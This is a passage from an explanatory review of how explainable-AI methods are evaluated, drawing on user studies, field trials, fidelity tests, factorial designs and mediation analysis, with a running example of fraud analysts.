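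Most of the AI systems in these experiments classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. The same researchers have since used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Its averages are similar to the earlier ones, with teams doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

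This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over the person alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Explanations may also have helped only by making people follow a better AI more often. Most of the experiments cannot rule this out, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

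Results in medicine are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives large and small studies equal weight, and some of the six may have been too small to detect a real effect.

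### Trials in hospitals and companies

Some recent medical studies include the condition that was missing in 2018. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the predictions. The last increase was not significant. The surgeons did the conditions in that order, so practice may have contributed to both gains.

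*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a system that a hospital in China has used since December 2022 to recommend insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients without the AI, with its recommendation alone, and with both its recommendation and explanation. The researchers compared these choices with those of an expert panel and report a slight improvement in accuracy that was not significant. The test used stored records, so it could not show whether patients' blood sugar was better controlled.

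Trials on patients usually compare a whole system with ordinary care. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a randomised trial in which one group of doctors had an early warning system for low blood pressure during surgery. Their patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. This is much stronger evidence of a practical benefit than a score on old records, but it does not show which part of the system produced it.

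Companies can run much larger trials because their employees take part during normal work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 online chats. For 17 days in August 2024, a randomly chosen group supervised an AI system that handled suitable chats, while still answering the other chats themselves. The researchers used records from the previous 14 days to check that the two groups were similar before the experiment.

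This trial randomly assigned who had the AI, so it tests the system and not an explanation. The same design could test an explanation if a company gave every worker the AI and randomly chose who also saw its reasons. Researchers would still need to look at all of a worker's chats, because reading explanations might leave her less time for the chats she handles herself.

Field trials can also show that a system has changed the task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers. An AI chatbot filtered out people who weren't interested, which left the agents with harder calls, and the less skilled agents became slower. Something similar could happen in fraud detection if a better model cleared all the easy payments. The analysts' accuracy would fall even if they and the tool were both doing well,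 so the company would have to measure losses across all payments, including those no analyst saw.

### Too few experts and too little time

Experts are scarce, and a small group can't easily produce a precise result. Suppose analysts are right on 82% of payments and an explanation would raise this to 84%. Researchers would need about 5,500 payments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold. At a minute per payment, three analysts would each need more than 200 hours to cover the seven conditions of the 2022 experiment. The 500 payments per condition in that experiment were enough to reliably detect only gains of at least six or seven percentage points.

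Measuring money instead of correct answers can make the problem worse, because a few large payments may determine the result. Adding more payments also doesn't make up for having few analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted their decision-time results for differences between the three analysts and reached the same conclusions, but the results are still weak evidence about analysts at another company, who may have different experience or habits.

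A short experiment may also miss how people's use of a system changes. Analysts might rely on the lists at first and later ignore them, or need weeks to learn which reasons to take seriously. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each answer whether it was right, which gave them a chance to learn when the AI failed. The fraud analysts got no such feedback. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose training analysts on each type of explanation, reviewing their performance, and then measuring only the decisions they make afterwards. This would be more realistic but would take even more of the analysts' time.

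### Finding out why a system failed

When a whole-system test shows no benefit, researchers can't tell from that result alone what to fix. The lists in the 2022 fraud experiment may have described the model badly, or described it well but in a form that the analysts couldn't use. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suspect that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, in which case the analysts would have learned little even from a perfect list.

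The first experiment gives some reason to doubt the lists. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their listed features, although they explained the same scores. LIME used just 34 of the 111 available features, and one of these appeared in almost 90% of its lists. It is unlikely that all the methods gave a full account of the model, but these differences don't show which method was wrong or whether that affected the analysts' decisions.

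Interviews after the second experiment suggest a different problem, with what the lists leave out and how the tool presents them. The analysts said the lists had helped them decide where to look, but they wanted to know how the listed features related to past decisions. They also wanted the screen to use the explanation to make the relevant details more prominent, to save them time. Researchers could miss both needs if they only checked the lists' fidelity.

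Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to narrow down the causes. They start from the fact that software calculates this kind of explanation from the case's features and the model's output. The explanation therefore contains no information that isn't already in those two. A perfect reasoner who had them would gain nothing from it, so an explanation can help only because people don't make full use of what they have. Guo and colleagues measure three things:

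- **Theoretical value** is how much a perfect reasoner would gain from the details of each case, compared with making the same decision every time.
- **Human-complementary value** is how much of that possible gain people's existing decisions do not already capture.
- **Behavioural value** is how much people's results actually change when they see the explanation.

Suppose half of the 100 invented payments are fraudulent and a perfect reasoner would judge 95 correctly. Approving every payment would be right 50 times, so the theoretical value is 45 payments. The analyst already gets 78 right with the model's advice, which leaves at most 17 for the list to add. Since she still gets 78 right with the list, its behavioural value is zero. The task had room for improvement, so the problem lies with the list or the way she used it. If a perfect reasoner could get only 79 right, no list could have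 helped much, and the researchers would learn more from a different task than from a different explanation.

Guo and colleagues applied the first step to a medical decision based on patient records and chest X-rays. Using this information perfectly would have improved the decision score by about 25%. The explanations alone carried much less information, so even an ideal doctor would have needed the X-ray and the record. Estimating what a perfect reasoner could do is difficult with images, because a program can memorise each one and appear to make no mistakes. To avoid this, the researchers grouped similar cases and checked the estimate on new ones.

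These three values can show that an explanation had room to help but didn't, though not whether the analyst misread the list, ignored it or believed something false in it. To separate those causes, researchers would also have to test the list's fidelity and the analyst's understanding, or vary the parts of the system independently in a factorial experiment.

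## Whether results at one level predict results at another

Researchers often assume that success at one level leads to success at the next. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built this assumption into a large programme on explainable AI. Zhang, Hall and colleagues describe the programme's framework in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (2022). A good explanation is expected to create trust and improve the user's mental model, and the better mental model is expected to improve the user's performance.

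If results at one level reliably predicted results at another, a company could choose between two lists of reasons for its fraud tool with a deletion test or a short questionnaire, instead of an experiment that can take hundreds of hours of analysts' time. Several teams have tested this by measuring results at two levels and checking whether they agree.

### A simplified task and a real one

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI, which was wrong about a quarter of the plates, answered the same question and explained itself in two ways:

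- **Examples:** four photographs of other meals that the AI considered similar.
- **Ingredients:** a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, a simplified substitute for the real one. They saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves. 65 saw the AI's advice with explanations, 19 saw the advice alone, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, in a counterbalanced order.

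| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Real task: examples | Real task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers overall | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the explanations that used examples in the proxy task, but those that used ingredients in the real one. The differences in trust were small but statistically significant, and Buçinca and colleagues obtained the same main results when they repeated both experiments. A team that ran only the proxy task would have wrongly predicted which explanation users would trust in the real task.

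Trust also predicted performance poorly within the real task. People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed examples, but they were worse at rejecting its wrong advice. This hardly affected their total scores, because the AI was correct on three-quarters of the plates, and people did about equally well on those with either explanation. If the AI had made more mistakes, people would probably have scored higher with examples.

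People predicted the AI equally well with both explanations in the proxy task, which matched the real task, where overall accuracy was also about equal. But the proxy results didn't indicate that one explanation would help people catch more errors.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because participants paid more attention to the explanations in the proxy task. There, participants had to study the explanation to answer, and they found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding than the examples. In the real task, they could skip a demanding list and follow the advice. The researchers did not measure attention directly, but a third study offers some support. They asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the real task, which probably made them examine the explanations more closely. Eight preferred the examples, as in the proxy task. However, these 11 people were mostly graduate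 students and may have differed from the online participants in other ways.

### Predicting a model and using it

A person who can predict a model should, in theory, know when to follow it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using predictions from a linear formula. The formula had either two or eight features, and only some participants could see it. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so differences in behaviour between groups could be attributed to how the model was presented.

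The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Unsurprisingly, those who could see the two-feature formula made the best guesses, since they only had to add up $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. But their final estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people given an eight-feature model with its formula hidden (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped them, since its estimates for ordinary apartments were better than theirs.

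The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added so much for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, or how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

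weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

For example, someone who raises their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. This time, people who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment themselves.

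The fourth experiment tested whether the formula distracted people from the apartment. Without a warning, people who could see the formula corrected the model less than those who couldn't, as before. When the screen pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly. A fraud analyst busy reading a list of reasons could similarly overlook something odd about the payment.

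The presentation that made the model easiest to predict did not make people follow it more, and showing the formula often made them worse at noticing a large error. However, in the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst both at predicting the model and at estimating prices themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the results they had planned to look for.

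### Ratings and actual understanding

Asking people whether an explanation helps is easier than testing whether it does. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) did both with 32 students, some of whom took part twice. The students predicted how one model would classify film reviews or how another would classify people's incomes, first without explanations and then with them. The researchers balanced the cases so that nobody could do well by guessing the true answer.

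One study tested five types of explanation, including LIME and a combination of several methods. After seeing an explanation, students rated from 1 to 7 how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income data, LIME had the highest average rating and improved students' predictions of the system's output by about 11 percentage points. The combination had the second-highest rating but improved predictions by only 0.3 points.

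Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict correctly how the model would respond to a changed input. For the film reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the change in correct predictions as a rating rose from 4 to 5 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points. For the income data, it was −2.6 to +5.3 percentage points.

These ranges include zero, but they also include associations strong enough to be useful. For example, if each extra point on the scale meant 5 percentage points more correct predictions, an explanation rated 6 would be associated with about 20 percentage points more correct predictions than one rated 2. Hase and Bansal point out that they have not shown there is no association. Their result is a good reason not to assume that ratings measure understanding. Other researchers sometimes go too far and cite such results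 as proof that ratings are worthless.

### Automatic scores and human accuracy

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared the automatic scores of explanations with how well people performed when using them. They asked 320 lay people to decide whether an AI had labelled images correctly. Half saw ImageNet photographs of many kinds of objects, and the other half saw dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the AI's label and its confidence, and most also saw one type of visual explanation.

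| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map from GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that matter most | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map from software that ignores the AI and finds the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images from the training data | 76.1% | 57.2% |

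The AI's label was wrong for two-thirds of the images, some of which the researchers had altered to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any of the groups judging dogs. When the researchers instead weighted the unaltered images by how often each kind occurs in practice, heat maps did seem to help on ImageNet, where people were right 84.8% of the time with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heat map. On dogs, the teams with confidence scores or heat maps still did worse than the AI alone.

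The software that ignores the AI is a useful control because its heat maps contain no information about how the AI reached its answer. In the results above, people did about as well with these maps as with GradCAM's, and on dogs they did significantly better than with Extremal Perturbation's. People don't seem to have benefited here from whatever the genuine maps showed about the AI.

The three automatic scores all measured how well a heat map matched a box a person had drawn around the object. One of them, the pointing game, counts a map as correct if its brightest point lies inside the box. Nguyen and colleagues report that all three correlated poorly with how well people performed with the AI. This makes sense for the dogs, since a map can score perfectly by highlighting the animal without helping anyone tell its breed. The researchers also calculated the scores only for images the AI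 had labelled correctly, so the scores could not measure whether a map helps people notice a wrong label.

However, the pointing game doesn't measure fidelity. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network may recognise an object by features that people would not expect, such as something in the background. A map that correctly highlights the background would then fail the pointing game. The poor correlation therefore doesn't show whether a fidelity measure such as a deletion test would have predicted people's performance better.

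### Fidelity, learning and trust

Zhang and colleagues at Cardiff University varied the fidelity of explanations. They asked 57 psychology students to learn how an AI used seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour, to sort wines into two regions of origin. Some students had no explanation, while the others saw a decision tree with one, two or three levels of questions. A deeper tree was meant to match the AI's behaviour more closely.

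Students with any of the trees were more accurate than those without one, but the depth of the tree made almost no difference to accuracy. Students took about three times as long to use the deepest tree as the shallowest. Their trust in the AI and their ratings of how well they understood it rose with depth. Students with one-level or two-level trees generally trusted the AI less than those with no tree, so a very simple explanation may be worse for trust than none.

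The similar accuracy doesn't show that fidelity is irrelevant to performance, because the task was easy enough for students to do well with any tree, leaving little room for improvement. The rise in trust is also hard to attribute to fidelity, because the deeper trees were longer and took more effort. Students may have trusted them because they looked thorough. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that people who have worked hard to use a system may persuade themselves to trust it. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test a long tree that describes the AI badly.

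The students did better with a tree than after it was taken away, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that some of the learning lasted. The evidence for this is limited because students with trees had sorted 120 wines before they were tested without one, while the control group had sorted only 60 before its test.

### Weak links and links too small to detect

A study may find no link because none exists or because it could not have detected one. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured the link comparatively precisely. They gave 286 people 14 multiple-choice questions, along with advice from a simulated agent that was wrong five times. Each person received one of seven kinds of explanation or none, then rated how explainable the agent was and how much they trusted it.

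The two ratings correlated at 0.56 with each other, but each correlated at only about 0.15 with the number of correct answers. With 286 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.15 runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.26, so the link is probably real but weak, accounting for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. With 57 people, the same correlation would have had an interval of about −0.1 to 0.4, which is compatible with either no link or a fairly strong one.

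Even the weak link between trust and performance may exist because doing well raised trust, rather than the other way around. Participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question, so those who did well may have given the agent some of the credit when they rated it.

Questionnaire answers seem to correlate much more with each other than with performance. Zhang and colleagues also found a high average correlation, 0.63, between trust and self-rated understanding. This may only show that people who like a tool rate it highly on everything, but a company could easily mistake it for evidence that understanding its tool makes analysts work better.

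The table compares how much can be concluded from each study:

| Study | Levels compared | Link found | How conclusive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Trust in a proxy task and in the real task | Reversed | Repeated by the same team, but with only two kinds of explanation |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Trust and rejecting wrong advice | Opposite directions | Significant, with the same limitation |
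| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Predicting the model and following it | None found | Good evidence against a large link: the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 |
| Hase and Bansal | Ratings and predicting the model | None found | Inconclusive: a useful link is still possible |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Position of the heat map and team performance | Poor correlation | Says little about fidelity |
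| Zhang and colleagues | Fidelity and accuracy | None found | Inconclusive: the task was too easy |
| Silva and colleagues | Trust and accuracy | About 0.15 | Fairly good evidence of a weak link between people's trust and their scores |

A link found across people may not hold across types of explanation, and adding participants does not solve this problem. In Silva and colleagues' study, people who trusted the agent more did slightly better. A company choosing an explanation, however, needs to know whether the one people trust most is also the one with which they perform best. Participants in the study rated some types of explanation clearly higher for explainability than others, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between types.

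Researchers need many explanations as well as many people to measure that second kind of link. With only two explanations, a meaningless score has a one in two chance of ranking them correctly. With three, such as LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, the chance is one in six. For the same reason, a single reversal like the one in the food experiments shows that a proxy can be misleading, but not how often it is.

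### The case for keeping low-level tests

Fidelity tests can still rule out a false explanation. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers gave film reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Only these words could reveal the label, and the model learned to get more than 97% of the labels right, so it must have relied on them. Some people treat a model's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each word, as an explanation. Yet these words received only 8.6% of the attention, though they made up 7.9% of all the words. The researchers could therefore show, without a user study, that the attention weights barely reflected what the model relied on.

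A user study that measures only trust might favour a false explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it. A performance test can also favour a false explanation, for example when an inaccurate list happens to make the fraud analyst look again at a payment. An inaccurate explanation may be acceptable to a company that only wants fewer errors, but not to a customer who asks why the bank rejected her.

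Some proxies predict results at the next level up. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations needed to work out a model's output by hand. In a study with 1,000 participants, people made more errors at this task as the number of operations rose. The count is therefore a reasonable substitute for testing whether people can follow a simple model step by step, but it doesn't show that they would make better decisions with the model.

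For some uses of a model, people's ability to simulate it is the real goal rather than a proxy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention field workers who apply decision rules themselves. These workers need a model they can simulate, so a simulation test directly measures an ability their work requires. A fraud analyst always has the score on her screen, so for her work the same test is only a proxy.

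How well a proxy works therefore depends on what it shares with the real task. The food experiments suggest that it matters whether people pay similar attention in both, because a test that forces people to read an explanation can't show whether they would read it at work. Replacing the participants with software creates a similar problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanation.

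A company can reasonably use cheap tests to discard lists that misdescribe the model or that nobody can follow. The evidence that these tests can identify the best remaining list is much weaker. Before using a score to make that choice, the company would need to check it against its own analysts' decisions, preferably with more than two or three kinds of explanation.

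## Experimental designs that connect the levels

Researchers have four ways to judge a whole system and still learn which part made the difference. They can test the parts before the whole, vary two parts in the same experiment, trace an explanation's effect through what people think and understand, or calculate in advance how much any explanation could help.

### Testing the parts before the whole

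Sokol and Vogt compare XAI systems with ordinary software. Engineers run unit tests on each component by itself, integration tests on groups of components, system tests on the complete program, and acceptance tests to check that it meets its users' needs. Sokol and Vogt want researchers to test explanations in the same stages, with automated tests for the software and user studies for the display.

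One of their examples is LIME, which most researchers treat as a single tool. It has three components that developers can change independently:

- **Feature representation** turns the input into terms a person can read. For the fraud tool, it might turn "04:07" into "early morning".
- **Data sampling** makes the altered copies of the payment.
- **Explanation generation** fits a simple formula to the model's scores for those copies.

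For the fraud tool, the four stages might look like this:

| Stage | What researchers test | Question (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Data sampling alone | Do the altered payments look like real ones? |
| Integration test | LIME's three components together | Does LIME list the right features for a model whose formula is known? |
| System test | Model, list, screen and analyst | Do analysts judge more payments correctly with the list than without it? |
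| Acceptance test | The tool in the company's daily work | Does the company lose less money in the time its analysts have? |

Testing in stages makes a fault easier to find. If LIME lists the wrong features for the known formula, developers can change the sampling and try again before taking up the analysts' time. A faulty explainer can also distort a user study, because people may seem unable to use lists of features when in fact the lists were wrong. Sokol and Vogt warn that an effective but incorrect explanation can be dangerous, and that a correct but ineffective one can be a wasted effort.

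Sokol and Vogt also make a more disputable claim about counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the output. They argue that researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people, so a new algorithm for producing it needs only automatic tests. These tests would check whether the stated change alters the model's output and whether it meets measurable requirements, such as changing few features. Sokol and Vogt would reserve user studies for new types of explanation and new ways of presenting them.

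This is reasonable if the new algorithm produces the same explanations faster, but less so if it produces different ones. Suppose one algorithm's explanation is that the tool would have approved a payment if the account had been two years old, and another's is that it would have approved the payment if the order had been $60 smaller and placed at nine in the morning. Both explanations are correct and change few features. The first directs the analyst to the customer's history, which she can check, while the second gives her little to investigate. Automatic metrics for counterfactual explanations haven't consistently matched users' ratings, so good scores on them don't show that analysts would find the two equally useful.

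Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. Suppose the software divides the fraud score correctly among 111 features, and readers understand a chart of six. In the combined system, the six features on the screen may account for only a third of the score, and the analyst may take them for the whole explanation. Engineers run integration tests to catch problems like this, so the analogy with software supports testing a new algorithm together with the display.

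Sokol and Vogt warn that the results of user studies don't necessarily transfer from one use to another, and that the quality of the model can skew an evaluation. Findings from earlier studies of counterfactual explanations may therefore not apply well to fraud analysts who have a minute for each payment. Developers of a new algorithm probably don't need to show again that people can follow a counterfactual statement, but a company that puts the algorithm into its tool still needs to test the whole system with its own analysts.

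### Varying two parts in one experiment

Even a careful system test uses one particular model, and the explanation might have a different effect with another. In a factorial experiment, researchers test every combination of two or more factors. To test two models, each with and without explanations, they need four groups. The figures below are invented and give the accuracy of the person and the AI together.

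| | No explanation | Explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 82% | 86% | +4 |
| Weak model | 70% | 66% | −4 |
| Average | 76% | 76% | 0 |

The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the versions of the other factor. Here the main effect of the explanation is zero, and the main effect of the model is 84 − 68 = 16 points. The interaction is the difference between the explanation's effects with the two models, 4 − (−4) = 8 points. The explanation matters, but whether it helps depends on the model. This could happen if people follow advice more often when it comes with an explanation, which helps only when the advice is usually right.

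Researchers who tested only the strong model would recommend the explanation, and those who tested only the weak one would reject it. A reviewer who averaged the two studies' results would conclude that explanations make no difference.

Few studies could detect such a pattern. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies. Of these, 76 tested one unified system, so they couldn't show how the model's performance affected anything else. Only two compared several models within the same system. In one, users were more satisfied when the model was better, and in the other, they performed better.

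Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a factorial design in their apartment-price experiments, which let them see that one combination, the larger model with its formula visible, gave the worst results.

Replacing the model usually changes both the accuracy of the advice and the lists, because the lists now describe a different model. If the weak model's lists are harder to understand, the interaction might be due to that rather than to the accuracy of its advice. Researchers could check this by adding two more groups, one for each model, that see placebo lists. If those groups also reach 86% with the strong model and 66% with the weak one, the content of the lists probably doesn't explain the interaction.

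### What the four groups cost

Chance affects the estimate of an interaction more than the estimate of a main effect. The usual measure of this effect of chance is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Suppose N participants are divided equally among the four groups, and individual accuracy has a standard deviation of σ in each. The average accuracy of n people has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between two independent averages has a variance equal to the sum of their variances.

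- **Main effect:** researchers compare two averages, each based on N/2 people. The variance is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, so the standard error is 2σ/√N.
- **Interaction:** researchers combine four averages, each based on N/4 people. The variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, so the standard error is 4σ/√N.

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who derives this in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), also assumes a typical interaction is half the size of the main effect. Its ratio to its standard error is therefore a quarter of the main effect's. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the main effect.

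The factor of 16 depends on that assumption about size. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, an effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If σ is 10 percentage points, the numbers work out as follows:

| Effect with the strong model | Effect with the weak model | Main effect | Interaction | People needed for the main effect | People needed for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
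| +5 | +3 | 4 | 2 | 196 | 3,136 |
| +6 | +2 | 4 | 4 | 196 | 784 |
| +8 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 196 | 196 |
| +4 | −4 | 0 | 8 | No effect to detect | 196 |

Detecting a complete reversal, as in the last row, takes relatively few participants. Researchers would need about 392 people to confirm separately that the explanation helps with the strong model and hurts with the weak one. They would need many more to show that an explanation helps with both models but slightly more with one.

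With 196 people, researchers would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the two-point interaction in the first row. A significant result would probably be a large overestimate. Gelman calculates that significant estimates in this situation average 2.4 standard errors, which here means almost seven points instead of two.

Some researchers avoid this problem by declaring an interaction because one effect is significant and the other isn't. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticises this reasoning. Suppose an experiment with 400 people finds that an explanation adds four points with the strong model (p = 0.005) and two points with the weak one (p = 0.16). The difference between the effects is two points with a standard error of two, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.32), so the experiment doesn't show that the explanation works only with the strong model.

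Researchers can estimate the main effects of both the explanation and the model from the same 196 people, as precisely as from two separate experiments each with 196 people. They need to check how their software defines a main effect. If it codes the weak model as 0 and the strong one as 1, the effect it reports for the explanation applies only to the weak model. In the invented case this would be −4, although the average effect is zero.

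A company with three fraud analysts would have to have each of them review payments from all four conditions. Even if every decision counted as independent, detecting the eight-point interaction would take about 3,400 decisions, or 19 hours per analyst at one minute per decision. The result would still apply mainly to those three people.

### Path models

A factorial experiment can show that an explanation works differently with two AI models, but it may not show why. A path model represents a possible reason as a diagram of arrows, such as the DARPA programme's chain from explanation to mental model to performance. Researchers then estimate the strength of each arrow from data.

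Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems*, developed an influential framework of this kind for software that suggests films or products. Researchers in that field had mostly worked on the accuracy of the algorithms, on the premise that users would notice better recommendations and be more satisfied. The framework divides this premise into stages that researchers can measure separately:

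- **Objective system aspects** are what developers control, such as the algorithm and the display.
- **Subjective system aspects** are users' perceptions, such as whether the recommendations seem good or varied.
- **Experience** is how users evaluate the system, the process of choosing and the choice they made.
- **Interaction** is what users do, such as how much they browse.

Personal and situational characteristics, such as knowledge of the subject or worries about privacy, can also affect how people experience and use a system. Measuring perceptions separately from experience lets researchers distinguish users who never noticed an improvement from users who noticed it but didn't care.

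Knijnenburg and colleagues tested the framework in four field trials and two controlled experiments. In all six, perceived quality or variety helped explain how the system affected users' experience. The questionnaires also made behaviour easier to interpret. Less browsing indicated that users found the system more effective, but a company that only counted clicks might have thought they had lost interest.

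Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, adapted the framework by adding a group of eight properties of the explanation itself, including its correctness, completeness and size. They then collected possible arrows from 29 papers and from the definitions of the properties. One chain leads from the size of an explanation through mental effort to understanding, and another arrow leads from correctness to trust. These are still hypotheses, which the researchers left for later user studies to test.

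In an imagined example of the framework, hospital staff decide whether to discharge a patient. A model predicts whether the patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days, and a chart shows each feature's contribution according to SHAP. The researchers first choose five outcomes: trust, controllability, understanding, reliance and performance. They then follow the framework's arrows backwards to find 12 properties that might influence these outcomes, such as the model's accuracy, the size of the explanation and how competent the model seems to staff. They measure all 17 variables and estimate the effects the arrows represent together, using structural equation modelling.

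This study would have trouble estimating the arrows that begin in the system. The hospital has only one model, so its accuracy is the same for everyone and can't explain why some staff trust it more than others. The size of the chart would also hardly vary if everyone saw similar patients. To estimate these effects, researchers would need several versions of the model or the explanation, preferably assigned at random as in a factorial experiment. The analysis would also need to allow for curved relationships. For example, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues expect curiosity to be highest for explanations of medium size, which a statistical model that fits only straight lines could miss completely.

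### Why a measured mediator doesn't prove a cause

A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. Suppose researchers randomly give half of a group of analysts the list of reasons, then measure everyone's understanding of the model on a scale from 0 to 100 and their accuracy on payments. To find out how much of the list's effect passes through understanding, they estimate two arrows:

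- *a* is the number of points by which the list raises understanding.
- *b* is the increase in accuracy that goes with each extra point of understanding, among analysts in the same condition.

The indirect effect, which supposedly passes through understanding, is *a* × *b*. The direct effect is whatever remains of the total. In this invented experiment, half the analysts in each condition are novices and half are veterans:

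| | Understanding without the list | Understanding with the list | Accuracy without the list | Accuracy with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40 | 50 | 72% | 76% |
| Veterans | 60 | 70 | 78% | 82% |

The list raises understanding by 10 points, so *a* is 10. In each condition, veterans score 20 points higher on understanding and 6 points higher on accuracy, so *b* is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. The indirect effect is 10 × 0.3 = 3 percentage points, out of a total effect of 4. The researchers would conclude that three-quarters of the benefit comes from better understanding.

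They could be completely wrong. Suppose the list works only because it makes analysts look at each payment twice, and their understanding of the model has no effect on accuracy. Veterans both understand the model better and judge payments better because of their experience. The numbers in the table would be the same, although the true indirect effect would be zero and the direct effect would be four points.

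Experience is a confound here because the researchers randomised who saw the list, but not who understood the model. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) makes this point about randomised experiments in general, and *Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models* (2021) describes how ignoring such a confound can make an indirect effect appear where none exists. Researchers can record experience and compare analysts with the same amount, but they may not think to record other confounds, such as effort. As a partial remedy, the 2016 paper shows how to calculate how far the true effects could be from the estimates if an unrecorded confound had a given strength.

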